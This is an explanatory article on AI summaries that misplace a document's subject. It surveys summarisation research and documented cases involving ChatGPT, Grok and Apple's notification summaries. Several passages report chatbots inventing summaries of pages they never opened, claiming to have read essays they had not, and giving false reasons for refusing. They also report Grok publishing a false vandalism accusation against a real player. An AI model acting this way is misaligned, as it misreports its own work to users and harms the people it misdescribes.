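# When AI summaries get the subject of a document wrong

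## What it means for a summary to be about the wrong subject

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots, search engines and news feeds use these models to summarise documents for people who have not read them. Many errors in these summaries affect only a detail, such as a date in an otherwise sound paragraph. Sometimes a summary gets the subject itself wrong. For example, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, turned "bricks", basketball slang for missed shots, into a news item about vandalism.

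The *domain* of a document is the subject area it belongs to, such as electrical engineering or sports news. A *superficial cue* is a feature that often accompanies a domain but does not prove that a document belongs to it, such as a word in the title, a web address, or a style of sentence. *Domain misattribution* occurs when a summary places a document in a domain it does not belong to. These terms have no sharp boundaries because domains overlap. A paper on neural networks that predict faults in power stations belongs to two domains, so a summary that mentions only one is incomplete but does not misattribute the paper.

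### How a language model writes a summary

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...", for which a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. To get a summary, a program typically gives the model the document and an instruction to summarise it, and the model continues from there. This loop doesn't require a separate step to establish what the document is about, and it doesn't check that the document is there.

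A model uses two sources of information for each prediction. The *context* is the text available to the model when it answers, including the prompt and any document supplied. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The word "sun" comes from parametric knowledge because it doesn't appear in the unfinished sentence. A summary needs both sources. Its facts should come from the document, while the grammar and the meaning of technical terms come from the weights.

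A model's output can be factually correct and still misrepresent its input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes tests in which models had to turn short structured facts, some deliberately false, into prose. One entry gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Llama4-Scout wrote 1620, the historical date, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly.

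### Faithful summaries and hallucinations

Research on summarisation often distinguishes between truth and fidelity to the source. A *faithful summary* makes only claims that the source document supports, whether or not they are true. A *hallucination* is content that a model states as fact without support in its source. These definitions follow *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which counts a summary as hallucinated if the document doesn't support every part of it. A summary can still paraphrase the document or include anything a reader could infer from it.

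Maynez and colleagues' main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had picked to run for mayor of London. One system's summary called his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a former mayor. They call this an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents material from the document. Another system called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic hallucination because the name appears nowhere in the article. A third added that the election would take place in 2016, which was factual but unfaithful because the article did not give the year. They would accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary, but they note that researchers disagree on this.

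A summary that places an electrical engineering paper in machine learning can consist entirely of true sentences about neural networks. Checking those sentences against an encyclopedia would miss the error, which only a comparison with the document exposes. An *entailment check* automates that comparison by testing whether a source text supports a given sentence. Maynez and colleagues found that measures of this type tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than the usual scores, which measure a summary's similarity to a human-written one.

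### No text, partial text and full text

How a summary comes to be about the wrong subject depends on how much of the document reached the model.

In the *no text* case, none of the document reaches the model. The model may have a title, a file name or a link, and everything else in the summary comes from parametric knowledge. A faithful summary is impossible, so the right response is *abstention*, in which the model says that it cannot answer or has not seen the document. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this condition. It gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, only the titles of news articles, American legal bills and medical studies, asked for a comprehensive overview of each topic, and measured how much of the real document's wording the overview reproduced. Overlap was higher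 for news than for the other two domains, which the paper attributes to greater exposure to news in training. Answering was appropriate because the prompt asked for an overview of a topic, but the result suggests that text written from a title is a guess whose quality varies with how common the subject was in the training data.

In the *partial text* case, the model receives only part of the document, such as an abstract, a search snippet, or the opening pages of a file too long to fit. A summary can then be faithful to everything the model received and still misdescribe the whole. Suppose a report on hospital finances opens with a long foreword about the history of nursing, and the model receives only the foreword. The foreword may support every sentence of the summary, so an entailment check against it would pass. Only a comparison with the complete report would reveal the error.

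Under *full text*, the context contains the words that identify the domain, so an error means that something else outweighed them. One possible cause, proposed by Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, is that the domain of a text triggers words typical of that domain, at the expense of what the text states. In their example, a business group in Scotland predicted that many firms would have a successful 2017. A summary produced with an earlier method got the domain right but replaced the prediction with stock wording from that domain, reporting that the group had issued a warning about the economy.

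To counter this, Chae and colleagues lowered the scores of words that the domain alone made likely, at points where the model was uncertain. On BBC articles, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 60.0 to 60.8 out of 100. They call the improvements modest, and the models, BART and PEGASUS, are small by current standards. The results give the hypothesis some support but don't show that it explains much of the problem. They also checked 500 articles by hand, which is perhaps more informative. The method represented each article's domain by three keywords, and in 120 cases they blamed an unsatisfactory summary on keywords that did not fully reflect the domain, since three words taken from a text are often too few to convey what it is about.

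A model with the full text may also summarise the wrong part of it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in which a model was told to summarise an article at a given location but summarised a different passage.

Familiarity with a domain appears to help a model guess a document's content from its title, but also to introduce errors when the model summarizes the full text. When Ramprasad and colleagues supplied the full texts, experts found more unsupported sentences in the summaries of news than in those of bills or medical studies. News summaries also contained more material from outside the source. They suspect that the models added what they had already learned about familiar topics. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two models and 50 articles per domain. The medical result also has a competing explanation, because the models copied more of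 those sources word for word and so had less room to err.

### A wrong subject and other kinds of error

An invented paper titled "Transformer failure under load" helps to distinguish a wrong subject from similar errors. In electrical engineering, a transformer is a device that changes the voltage of an alternating current. In machine learning, it is the type of neural network behind most language models. Suppose the paper is about the electrical device. Its author, an engineer named Ortiz, loaded 40 oil-filled transformers beyond their rating, and 12 of them failed.

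| Kind of error | Claim in the summary | What remains correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | Neural networks lose accuracy when too many users query them | Little beyond the title |
| Wrong person | An engineer named Ortega loaded 40 units, and 12 failed | The field, the test and the result |
| Wrong detail | 21 of the 40 units failed | The field, the author and the test |
| Overgeneralised finding | Transformers fail when loaded beyond their rating | The field and the direction of the result |
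| Wrongly named source | The paper appeared in a journal that never published it | Possibly all of the content |

An editor can fix most other errors in a summary by changing a name or a number, or by restoring a qualifier, but has to discard a summary on the wrong subject because its sentences don't match anything in the document.

Overgeneralisation has the most careful definition of the five. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three shifts between a scientific text and its summary: from a claim about a counted group to one about a whole category, from a past-tense result to a present-tense one, and from a description to a recommendation. The table's "Transformers fail" is an example of the first two. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and did not ask whether the text's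 own conclusions were justified, so they too measured faithfulness.

Existing lists of summary errors mostly cover errors in single claims. The instructions for an automatic judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) name ten kinds, including facts attached to the wrong entity, numerical errors, dropped qualifiers and over-generalisation. *HAD* (2025) adds confusion between individuals or events, and invented quotes or claims about real entities. The latter is its closest category to a wrongly named source. Neither these two categories nor the ten describe a summary whose claims all belong to another field. A judge using such a list would probably report many separate fabrications and miss their common origin.

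These kinds of error also overlap. A summary that confuses a chemist with a footballer of the same name may also get the topic wrong, describing football instead of chemistry.

### The odds of a domain

A simple calculation shows why the missing body of a document matters so much. Let *d* be a domain and let $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ be the cues in view. Then

$$P(d \mid c_1, \ldots, c_n) \propto P(d) \times P(c_1 \mid d) \times \cdots \times P(c_n \mid d)$$

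The chance of a domain given the cues is proportional to its prior chance, meaning how common the domain is in general, times the chance of each cue in that domain. This is Bayes' rule, assuming the cues occur independently within a domain. With two candidate domains, odds are easier to work with because each cue multiplies them by the ratio of its chances in the two domains.

Take the invented paper again, with invented numbers. The title alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for machine learning over electrical engineering. The body contains the words "oil" and "winding", each 50 times likelier in an electrical engineering paper. After "oil" the odds are 50 to 9, or about 5.6 to 1, for electrical engineering. After "winding" they are

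$$\frac{50 \times 50}{9} = \frac{2500}{9} \approx 278$$

to 1 for electrical engineering. Two ordinary words have reversed a strong first impression. A model that never reads the body stays at 9 to 1 for the wrong domain.

The figure of 278 is somewhat too high, because "oil" and "winding" tend to occur together. If "winding" were only 5 times more likely in electrical engineering once "oil" had appeared, the final odds would still favor electrical engineering by about 28 to 1.

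Models do not compute this formula explicitly, and the picture is an idealisation. There are theoretical reasons to expect something like it, though. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, studied artificial documents, each of which followed a hidden "concept" that governed its word sequences. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the text has made each one:

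$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int P(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\, d(\text{concept})$$

Applied to domains instead of concepts, the formula also suggests why a summary about the wrong subject is so consistent. A model whose odds favor machine learning 9 to 1 based on the title will probably write a machine learning word early on, and that word becomes part of the context. If the word is "neural", and "neural" is 50 times more likely in machine learning, the odds for the next prediction rise to 450 to 1 without any new evidence about the document, so the rest of the summary is about machine learning too.

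Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, tested whether trained language models internally estimate a document's topic. They used a standard statistical topic model to describe each document in a collection as a mixture of topics such as war, weather or music. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict that mixture from a language model's internal representation of the document. This worked for GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. They also trained small models on artificial documents whose true topics were known. In the easiest setting, the classifier identified the main topic correctly in 83% of cases, compared with 87% for the topic model. The representations therefore contain information about the topic, but a classifier of this kind cannot show whether that information affects what the model writes.

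In tests, language models have departed from Bayes' rule. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information, and found violations. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a new sentence moved a model's odds between two options, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as a favourite author, and compared the shift with what Bayes' rule required. The models had no chat training, and none was much above 14 billion parameters. Their odds tended to move in the right direction but not far enough. On a log scale, the typical shift ranged from about 30% of the required size in one of the smallest models to 48% in the largest.

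For the transformer paper, a shift of 48% would leave the odds at about 5 to 1 for electrical engineering instead of 278 to 1, and a shift of 30% would leave them nearly even. These figures are illustrative, since Imran and colleagues did not test document domains, but they show how a model could have the decisive words in its context and still come close to choosing the wrong subject.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but that their performance improves drastically with modern reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and with the ability to run code. The tests made updating an explicit task, with probabilities to report after each piece of evidence, whereas a request for a summary includes no such task.

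## Summaries of web pages the chatbot never opened

People often ask a chatbot to summarise a web page by pasting its address into the chat. The address becomes part of the model's context, but the page's text is added only if the chatbot has a browsing tool, a separate program that fetches the page. If there is no such tool, or the tool fails, the model may have only the address. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had no browsing tool when it came out in late 2022, so in its early months every summary it wrote from a link alone was a no-text summary.

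Many users did not realise that ChatGPT couldn't open web pages. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) gave an example in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*. When ChatGPT was asked to list the processors on a Microsoft page about Windows 11, it produced a list and looked as though it had read the page. The model could draw on the page's address, which contained Microsoft's name, the words "supported Intel processors" and the version of Windows. The version label, 22H2, refers to the second half of 2022, and the training data of ChatGPT's models ended in 2021, which suggests that the model was not recalling the page from training.

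### Four invented addresses

To show what was happening, Willison made up four addresses on Ars Technica, a technology news site, and asked ChatGPT to summarise each one. None of the addresses led to a page.

| Headline words in the address | Date in the address | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift is secretly a panda | March 2023 | Refused, on the ground that the article was "entirely fictional" |
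| Taylor Swift discovers new breed of panda | March 2023 | Refused, on the ground that the article was fictitious and Ars Technica does not publish fake news |
| Taylor Swift argues for science education | March 2023 | Refused, on the ground that the article described an event that had not happened yet |
| Taylor Swift argues for science education | March 2021 | Summarised the article in detail |

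According to ChatGPT's summary, Swift had tweeted about science education to mark a National Science Teaching Association conference and had thanked science teachers for their work. ChatGPT added that the article mentioned her support for the 2017 March for Science and her criticism of politicians for denying climate change, and that it ended with a passage on the value of celebrity endorsements.

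None of the refusals gave the real reason, which was that ChatGPT could not open any page. In the panda cases it objected to the story and suggested that Willison might have clicked on satire made to look like news. In the third case it objected to the date, March 2023, although Willison ran the test that month.

The two web addresses about science education are the most informative pair because they differ in little except the year. Changing 2023 to 2021 turned a refusal into a full summary. Willison reports only one reply for each address, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another try, so the pair can't show how consistently changing the year has this effect. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT's response depended on whether such an article was plausible, not on whether it had the article.

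The refusals also made the invented summary more convincing. A chatbot that rejects absurd addresses and accepts a reasonable one behaves much like one that checks each page. Willison knew his addresses were fake, but after two refusals he still wondered whether OpenAI had added web access without his noticing.

The site's name in an address can also shape the summary. Willison suggested giving ChatGPT two made-up addresses about Nickelback fans demanding refunds, one on the *New York Times* site and the other on the site of *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. He recommended this as an amusing way to get text in the style of different publications. The model can take the topic from the headline words in the address and the genre from the site's name, and so write either a serious report or a joke without having seen any of the article.

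In another experiment he pasted in a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could view. This time ChatGPT declined and asked for the text or "a publicly accessible link", even though it could not open public links either. Google document addresses are made of random characters, which give no hint of the topic. That may be why ChatGPT declined here and not with the Swift article, although one example cannot establish this.

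### GPT-4 and Bing

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4, a stronger model, within days of the test, and Willison tried the same kind of request on it, asking for the list of processors. GPT-4 replied that it could not access live websites and that its training data ended in September 2021. It mentioned the generations of Intel chips that Windows 11 had supported up to then and told him to visit the Microsoft page. This answer is close to ideal because it separates what the model learned in training from what the page contains.

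However, GPT-4 invented an article without any warning when it was given the 2021 web address about Swift and science education. The invented article was an opinion piece for Ars Technica in which Swift argued that people need science literacy to deal with climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Willison could find no pattern in when GPT-4 refused and when it made something up.

The two invented articles about Swift contradict each other. The earlier model described a news report about a tweet, and GPT-4 described an essay by Swift herself. The articles share almost nothing except their subject, which both models got from the same headline words.

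Microsoft's Bing chatbot did better, mainly because of the software around the model. Mikhail Parakhin, a Bing executive, confirmed that the chatbot used the latest copy of a page in Bing's search index and made no live requests to websites. The index had no copy for Willison's Swift address. Bing searched for the address, then for the words in it, and replied that the article was not available. It then offered a summary of what Swift had done for science education "based on other sources". The summary was weak, citing her honorary doctorate from New York University and the references to landscapes and wildlife in her album *Folklore*. But Bing labelled it correctly, so a reader would know that the article was missing and that the rest was about Swift in general.

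### A browsing tool that could not get in

A few weeks after Willison's test, ChatGPT gained an experimental browsing mode. It displayed a notice when it had finished browsing and showed which page it had opened. In August 2024 Willison added a note to his article saying it was out of date, and changed "can't" in the title to "couldn't". He warned that other tools might still summarize pages they had not opened.

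ChatGPT could still invent summaries of pages it had not opened, even after it gained the ability to browse the web. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a link to one of his own articles and asked for a summary. Willison (2024) explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge blocked ChatGPT's browsing agent from the entire site through its robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a website's owner wants to keep out and the pages they should avoid. ChatGPT replied with a summary that Willison calls entirely invented.

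Willison thinks ChatGPT should have reported that it could not open the link. That seems clearly right, and the case for it was stronger in 2024 than in 2023. In 2023, when no link worked, a user could learn to distrust every summary of a link. By 2024 most links worked, so a user had good reason to expect a real summary and no easy way to know which sites had blocked the tool. Patel noticed the error because he had written the article himself.

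Willison's case is firm evidence that ChatGPT still invented content after it gained web access. It is weaker evidence that summaries get the subject wrong, because he reported hallucinated details but did not say whether the summary also got the article's topic wrong.

### Essays quoted but not read

Amanda Guinzburg's *Diabolus Ex Machina* (2025) shows screenshots of a longer exchange, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to link in a letter to a literary agent. This is harder than summarizing because it requires comparing the merits of several essays. According to a blogger who reposted her introduction, she began to wonder whether ChatGPT was reading the essays when it quoted lines she had not written and responded as if it had opened broken links. Guinzburg compares the experience to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going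 wrong.

ChatGPT eventually described its own conduct as "careless and dishonest". In his June 2025 essay *LLMs*, Gary Marcus writes that the model probably never read the links, but he warns against taking its self-criticism at face value. In his view, a language model has no intentions and so cannot lie in the ordinary sense. He thinks it produced the apology, like its earlier praise for the essays, because the words fitted the conversation so far.

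People who catch a chatbot in an error often ask it what went wrong and report the answer as a confession. But the answer is more generated text, and the model may have no record of why it wrote what it did. The invented quotations are better evidence, because Guinzburg could compare them with her essays. They are errors about what the essays say, and neither the blogger nor Marcus reports that ChatGPT mistook what any essay was about.

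### Why the error is hard to notice

News sites usually build an article's web address from its headline, and headlines usually describe the article, so a model that guesses from the address tends to get the subject right. Fast Company's *This ChatGPT feature has huge potential—but really needs work*, an undated article from ChatGPT's early period, shows that the rest of the summary can still be wrong. The writer gave ChatGPT links to his five most recent articles and compared the summaries with what he had written.

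| Article | What ChatGPT got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three free ChatGPT extensions for the Chrome browser | The general topic | Gave the number as five, named two that were not in the article and none that were |
| Phishing scams | Two of three pieces of advice | Described malware sent by email instead of a fake invoice that leads victims to phone a bogus help line |
| Four hidden features of YouTube TV | The general topic | Listed too many tips, most of them wrong |
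| Four sites with free Zoom backgrounds | Roughly the first three sentences | Added advice about professional calls that was not in the article |
| Little-known iPhone features | Two features | Added four tips and left out three |

All five summaries got the subject right, but none was usable. The phishing summary came closest to getting the subject wrong because it described a different kind of online fraud, which could matter to a reader who wanted to know what to look out for.

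The writer thought that ChatGPT could handle links, and attributed its errors to the freshness of the content, the tuning of the model and "basic reading" rather than to a failure to open his articles. He came closer to the likely explanation when he turned to books. Without a link, ChatGPT summarised David Morrell's novel *First Blood* correctly up to the last sentence, which put the hero, Rambo, in a jail cell, although he dies in the novel. The writer guessed that ChatGPT had assembled its answer from information it already had about Rambo, and that it had done the same with iPhones and Zoom backgrounds. This fits the finding of Ramprasad and colleagues that models given only a title reproduce more of a document when its subject is common in their training data. Many web pages discuss a well-known novel, but the model could not have learned from any page about an article published last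 week.

The odds calculation from the previous section can show how little a right subject proves. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the chatbot opened the page and that it did not. Suppose also that 99% of summaries of opened pages are on the right subject, and that 90% of summaries invented from a descriptive address are too. These numbers are made up. On seeing a summary with the right subject, the reader should move from even odds to

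$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1$$

to 1 that the chatbot opened the page, which is hardly a change. A detail that the address does not contain is much better evidence. If the names of the three browser extensions are correct in 95% of summaries of opened pages and in 1% of invented ones, then correct names raise the odds by a factor of 95. But to check the names the reader needs the article, and people mostly ask for a summary because they do not want to read the article.

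Patel, Guinzburg and the Fast Company writer were all checking summaries of their own work. Someone who asks about a stranger's article is much less likely to notice made-up content, so the known cases cannot be used to estimate how common the problem was, and they are probably a small and unusual part of the total.

### When the title points elsewhere

Guessing from a title fails more completely if the title is a figure of speech, a pun or a quotation. The clearest example is in *When The Oracle Lies*, a newsletter post apparently from mid-2025. The writer, who gives his first name as Nicholas, had read about a chatbot that kept making false statements about an author's work (probably Guinzburg's, from his description). To try the same thing, he gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a link to his own essay "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis.

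Nicholas's essay was about building software with generative AI. It described the excitement of creating an app almost instantly and the emptiness that followed, and it mentioned a comic book price guide he had once thought of developing. The essay shares its title with a 1984 television film with Raúl Juliá. ChatGPT replied that it had pulled the article from Substack, which hosts the newsletter, and described an essay about the film. It gave the film's background, praised Nicholas's analysis, suggested where he could take it further and added a YouTube link for watching the film. His essay did not mention the film, and he had never seen it.

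Nicholas objected, and ChatGPT apologised and wrote that it had now read the real piece. Its new summary described a personal essay on grief and emotional repression among men of his generation, centred on the loss of his brother, though Nicholas has never had a brother. ChatGPT described the essay he had written only after he pasted the full text into the chat. He found that description flattering but acceptable.

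ChatGPT got the subject of "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" wrong in two different ways. In its first reply, it treated the title as the name of an existing work. In the second, it treated the title as a metaphor, with memories as a bank balance and grief as a debt, and added a bereavement to match. Both readings are reasonable for someone who has only the title. Both summaries were also detailed and internally consistent, so a reader who did not know the essay could not have spotted the error from the summary alone.

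It is less clear how much text ChatGPT had for the first reply. According to Nicholas, his link led to a page that stood in front of the article. But the reply also carried source labels for his newsletter's site, Wikipedia and YouTube, which suggests that a search tool had found pages about the film. If so, the model had text in its context, some of it about a film with the same title as the essay. In Willison's test, by contrast, ChatGPT had no text beyond the prompt. A search for the words of a title can return pages about a different subject, and those pages can look like evidence for a wrong summary.

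ChatGPT wrote that it had answered "based solely on the title". This is plausible, but Nicholas had just asked whether it had assumed the subject from the title and their earlier chats, so the model may only have been agreeing with him. In the same reply, it wrote that it had now read the essay, which was false.

A reader of the post reported a similar experience after pasting in a link to a newsletter whose title was a pun only loosely connected with its subject. ChatGPT wrote something based on the title, apologised when challenged and then invented something else from the same title. The comment is a recollection with no date, model or transcript, so it is useful mainly as a sign that Nicholas's case was not unique.

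### What is known about newer chatbots

The evidence on more recent models is limited. In June 2025, Marcus suggested that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 might handle an exchange like Guinzburg's better because it could read web links, at least to some degree, but he expected it to keep inventing things in other situations. He did not report testing either prediction.

The latest dated case that names a model involves an uploaded file. *GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents*, posted on 12 December 2025 by a writer at the University of Virginia, describes an attempt to have ChatGPT edit a manuscript using co-authors' comments. The writer asked whether it could read comments embedded in a Word document, and it replied that it could. The writer then uploaded a short test file with comments about a cat and her favourite toys, and ChatGPT responded with remarks about dogs. After further questions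 and another attempt with the same file, it replied that it could not read embedded comments.

Here the upload worked, but ChatGPT could not read the comments. That makes it a partial-text case, which is a different technical failure from a blocked link. ChatGPT still wrote about material it did not have, and it described its own abilities correctly only after the user had caught the error. The case shows that a model released almost three years after Willison's test could still do this, but not how often. GPT-5.2 might well respond differently to a dead link, since a failed request can return an error message to the model.

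The documented cases also cover only some of the possible failures. Willison used pages that had never existed, Patel's link was to a site that blocked the tool, and Nicholas's led to an intermediate page. None involved a paywall, where a tool may receive only the headline and opening paragraph. Willison gave the same address to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing, but he reported only one reply from each, and none of these accounts includes a failure rate. A tester would have to measure it by running many links of each kind through a named model on a stated date, and repeat the test when the company changed the model or its browsing tool.

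A user can check a particular chatbot with a method Willison proposed in 2023. The user adds a few words to an address the chatbot appears to have read, confirms in a browser that the new address leads nowhere, and asks the chatbot for a summary. If the chatbot describes the non-existent page, this shows that it will write from the address alone. A refusal is harder to interpret, as the panda addresses showed, unless the chatbot gives the right reason.

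## Grok's vandalism story and Apple's news alerts

In April 2024, Grok misreported a basketball player's bad game as a crime. It was working from posts on X, many by people who had followed the game, which gave it far more information than a web address would have.

The Golden State Warriors' season ended on Tuesday 16 April with a 118–94 loss to the Sacramento Kings in Sacramento. Salao (2024), in *Klay Thompson gets meme treatment for goose egg in Warriors’ play-in exit*, reported that Klay Thompson, one of the Warriors' stars, played for 32 minutes, missed all ten of his shots (missed shots are "bricks" in basketball slang) and scored no points.

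By the next morning, X's list of trending topics included an item about a "Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree" (Axelrod, 2024). Engadget's *X's AI bot is so dumb it can't tell the difference* (2024) reproduces the full text, which its writer copied when the item ranked fifth on the list. Grok wrote that Thompson "has been accused of vandalizing multiple houses with bricks in Sacramento" and that the authorities were investigating. The item carried a small-print warning that Grok could make mistakes and a request to verify its outputs. Basketball fans responded with sarcastic posts confirming the story.

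X had begun testing these summaries only that month. According to Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News*, the summaries replaced the trending section for paying users, and Grok wrote each headline and paragraph from the latest posts. A few weeks after the game, X's owner, Elon Musk, described the design in Big Technology's *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*. He wrote that Grok sometimes analysed tens of thousands of posts for one summary and would rely on posts alone, not the text of news articles. If the feature already worked that way in mid-April, Grok had many posts about Thompson's game but no news report of it.

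### Slang or a joke

According to Engadget, Grok saw posts about Thompson "shooting bricks" and took the slang literally. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures by AI systems, repeats this explanation in *Incident 1183* (2025), but Engadget's article is the only report it lists. If that is right, the word "bricks" was a superficial cue that changed the story's subject from sport to crime.

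Another explanation is that Grok repeated a joke. Know Your Meme's *"My House Was Vandalized By Bricks" Copypasta* traces the history of a short text that fans copy and paste after a well-known player shoots badly. In it, the supposed victim of an attack describes damage to a house and a visit from the police, then names the player as the culprit. Fans posted a version about Thompson in large numbers on 16 and 17 April. Downer (2024) reproduces that version in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab*, so readers can compare the joke with Grok's story line by line.

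| Detail in Grok's story | Nearest match in the joke |
|---|---|
| Bricks damaged several houses | Bricks damaged the writer's house |
| Several people reported damage | Many users posted the text, each about "my house" |
| The bricks shattered windows | The writer's window is gone |
| The authorities are investigating | The sheriff comes, and the police ask who did it |
| Thompson stands accused | The writer names Thompson |
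| The community is shaken | The writer's hands were shaking |
| Nobody reported injuries | The writer begins by saying "I am ok" |
| The damage was in Sacramento | None, but the game was there |
| Thompson has not made a statement | None |
| The motive is unclear | None |

All the details in the left-hand column would suit a local crime report. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) lists the broken windows, the investigation and the absence of injuries among the details Grok made up. That seems too harsh if Grok had the joke in its context, because the joke contains a version of each. Only the missing statement and the unclear motive have no source in the joke or the game. Both are stock details in crime reports, and Grok probably supplied them from parametric knowledge.

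Some of the matches are weaker than others. Reporters often write that a crime has left a community shaken or that nobody was hurt, so a model already writing a crime story could have produced both lines without the joke. Broken windows are also an obvious result of throwing bricks at houses. But if the slang explanation is right, all these matches are coincidences. It also gives no particular reason for the houses, since posts about missed shots would mention a rim or a backboard.

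### What the timing shows

The joke is older than Grok's news feature, so Grok did not start it. Know Your Meme found a version from 23 March 2022 about Russell Westbrook, and one from April 2023 about two Memphis Grizzlies players that drew more than 43,000 likes. Grok could still have written its story before the joke about Thompson became popular.

Most reports from the time said the joke came before Grok's story. Overtime Heroics (2024), a sports site, wrote that satirical basketball accounts began accusing Thompson of vandalism on Tuesday, the day of the game, and Sportskeeda (2024) wrote that this prompted the AI's accusation. Axelrod thought that a viral post by LakeShowYo, a Los Angeles Lakers fan account, had "apparently fueled" the story. The number X assigns to each post encodes when it was posted, and the number of that post corresponds to 9:23 p.m. in Sacramento on 16 April.

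None of these reports gives the time Grok's story appeared. Downer's article about it went up at 11:35 a.m. Eastern time on 17 April, or 8:35 a.m. in Sacramento. If Grok drew on the LakeShowYo post, it wrote the story in the eleven hours between the post and Downer's article. Grok could also have written it earlier that evening, with or without drawing on other copies of the joke.

The number of copies is poor evidence because people posted more of them in response to the story. Sportskeeda described one fan's version, set in San Francisco, as a response to Grok's accusation. A count of all the copies from 16 and 17 April would mix posts that Grok could have read with posts making fun of it.

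Grok presented other jokes as news that month, which also supports the explanation that the vandalism story came from a joke. During the solar eclipse of 8 April, users joked about why the sun had disappeared, and Grok produced the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*. The Decoder describes another item based on a joke that the mayor of New York would send police into the subway to shoot an earthquake. Neither joke depended on slang. After the Warriors' defeat, Grok also congratulated Thompson's teammate Chris Paul on being "three years sober", which Axelrod explains as a reference to an addiction to the NBA Finals.

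The joke is therefore the more likely source, but the two explanations overlap because the joke depends on the double meaning of "bricks". A model that connected the word with missed shots would have had a good chance of detecting the joke. Downer blames both failures, writing that Grok neither recognised the joke nor understood the slang.

The kind of error depends on which explanation is right. If Grok had only posts about missed shots, it replaced their subject with a crime. If it had hundreds of copies of the joke, it stayed close to their literal words, and many of its sentences would pass an entailment check against them. The story would still be in the wrong domain, because the people who wrote those posts were talking about basketball. In that case, even a model that knew every slang term could have made the error by treating satire as witness testimony.

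X could settle the question by publishing the posts that Grok received and the time of the story's first version. Without those records, a researcher could collect posts from that night, delete every copy of the joke, and have the model write the news item many times. If it still produced vandalism stories, the slang alone was enough to cause the error. The researcher could then repeat the test with only the joke to see whether that was also enough. Experimenters already study models' errors by adding or removing a few stray words. The test would need the version of Grok that X was running in April 2024, since a newer model may have learned about the incident in training.

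### Apple's false alerts

Apple's notification summaries worked from much less text. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, groups an app's alerts and condenses them into one message, which MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) describes as a one-sentence overview. Willison understood that a model with about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on the phone, wrote these summaries. News alerts are usually headlines, so the model had to condense text that editors had already made very short and fit several unrelated stories into one line.

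Four of its errors drew particular attention between late 2024 and January 2025.

| Subject of the original news | Apple's summary | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The case of Luigi Mangione, accused of killing an American health insurance executive | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | The event |
| An International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | "Netanyahu arrested" | The stage of the case |
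| Luke Littler's win in a darts semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | The stage of the tournament |
| A Brazilian tennis player who had spoken publicly about being gay | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | The person |

The last two appeared on Friday 3 January 2025. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traces the tennis alert to BBC's *How Instagram post led to a trailblazing gay ATP player*, an interview with Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, who was 24 and had once ranked 204th in the world. His Instagram birthday message to his boyfriend had spread widely, and he had become the first active male professional tennis player to say publicly that he was gay.

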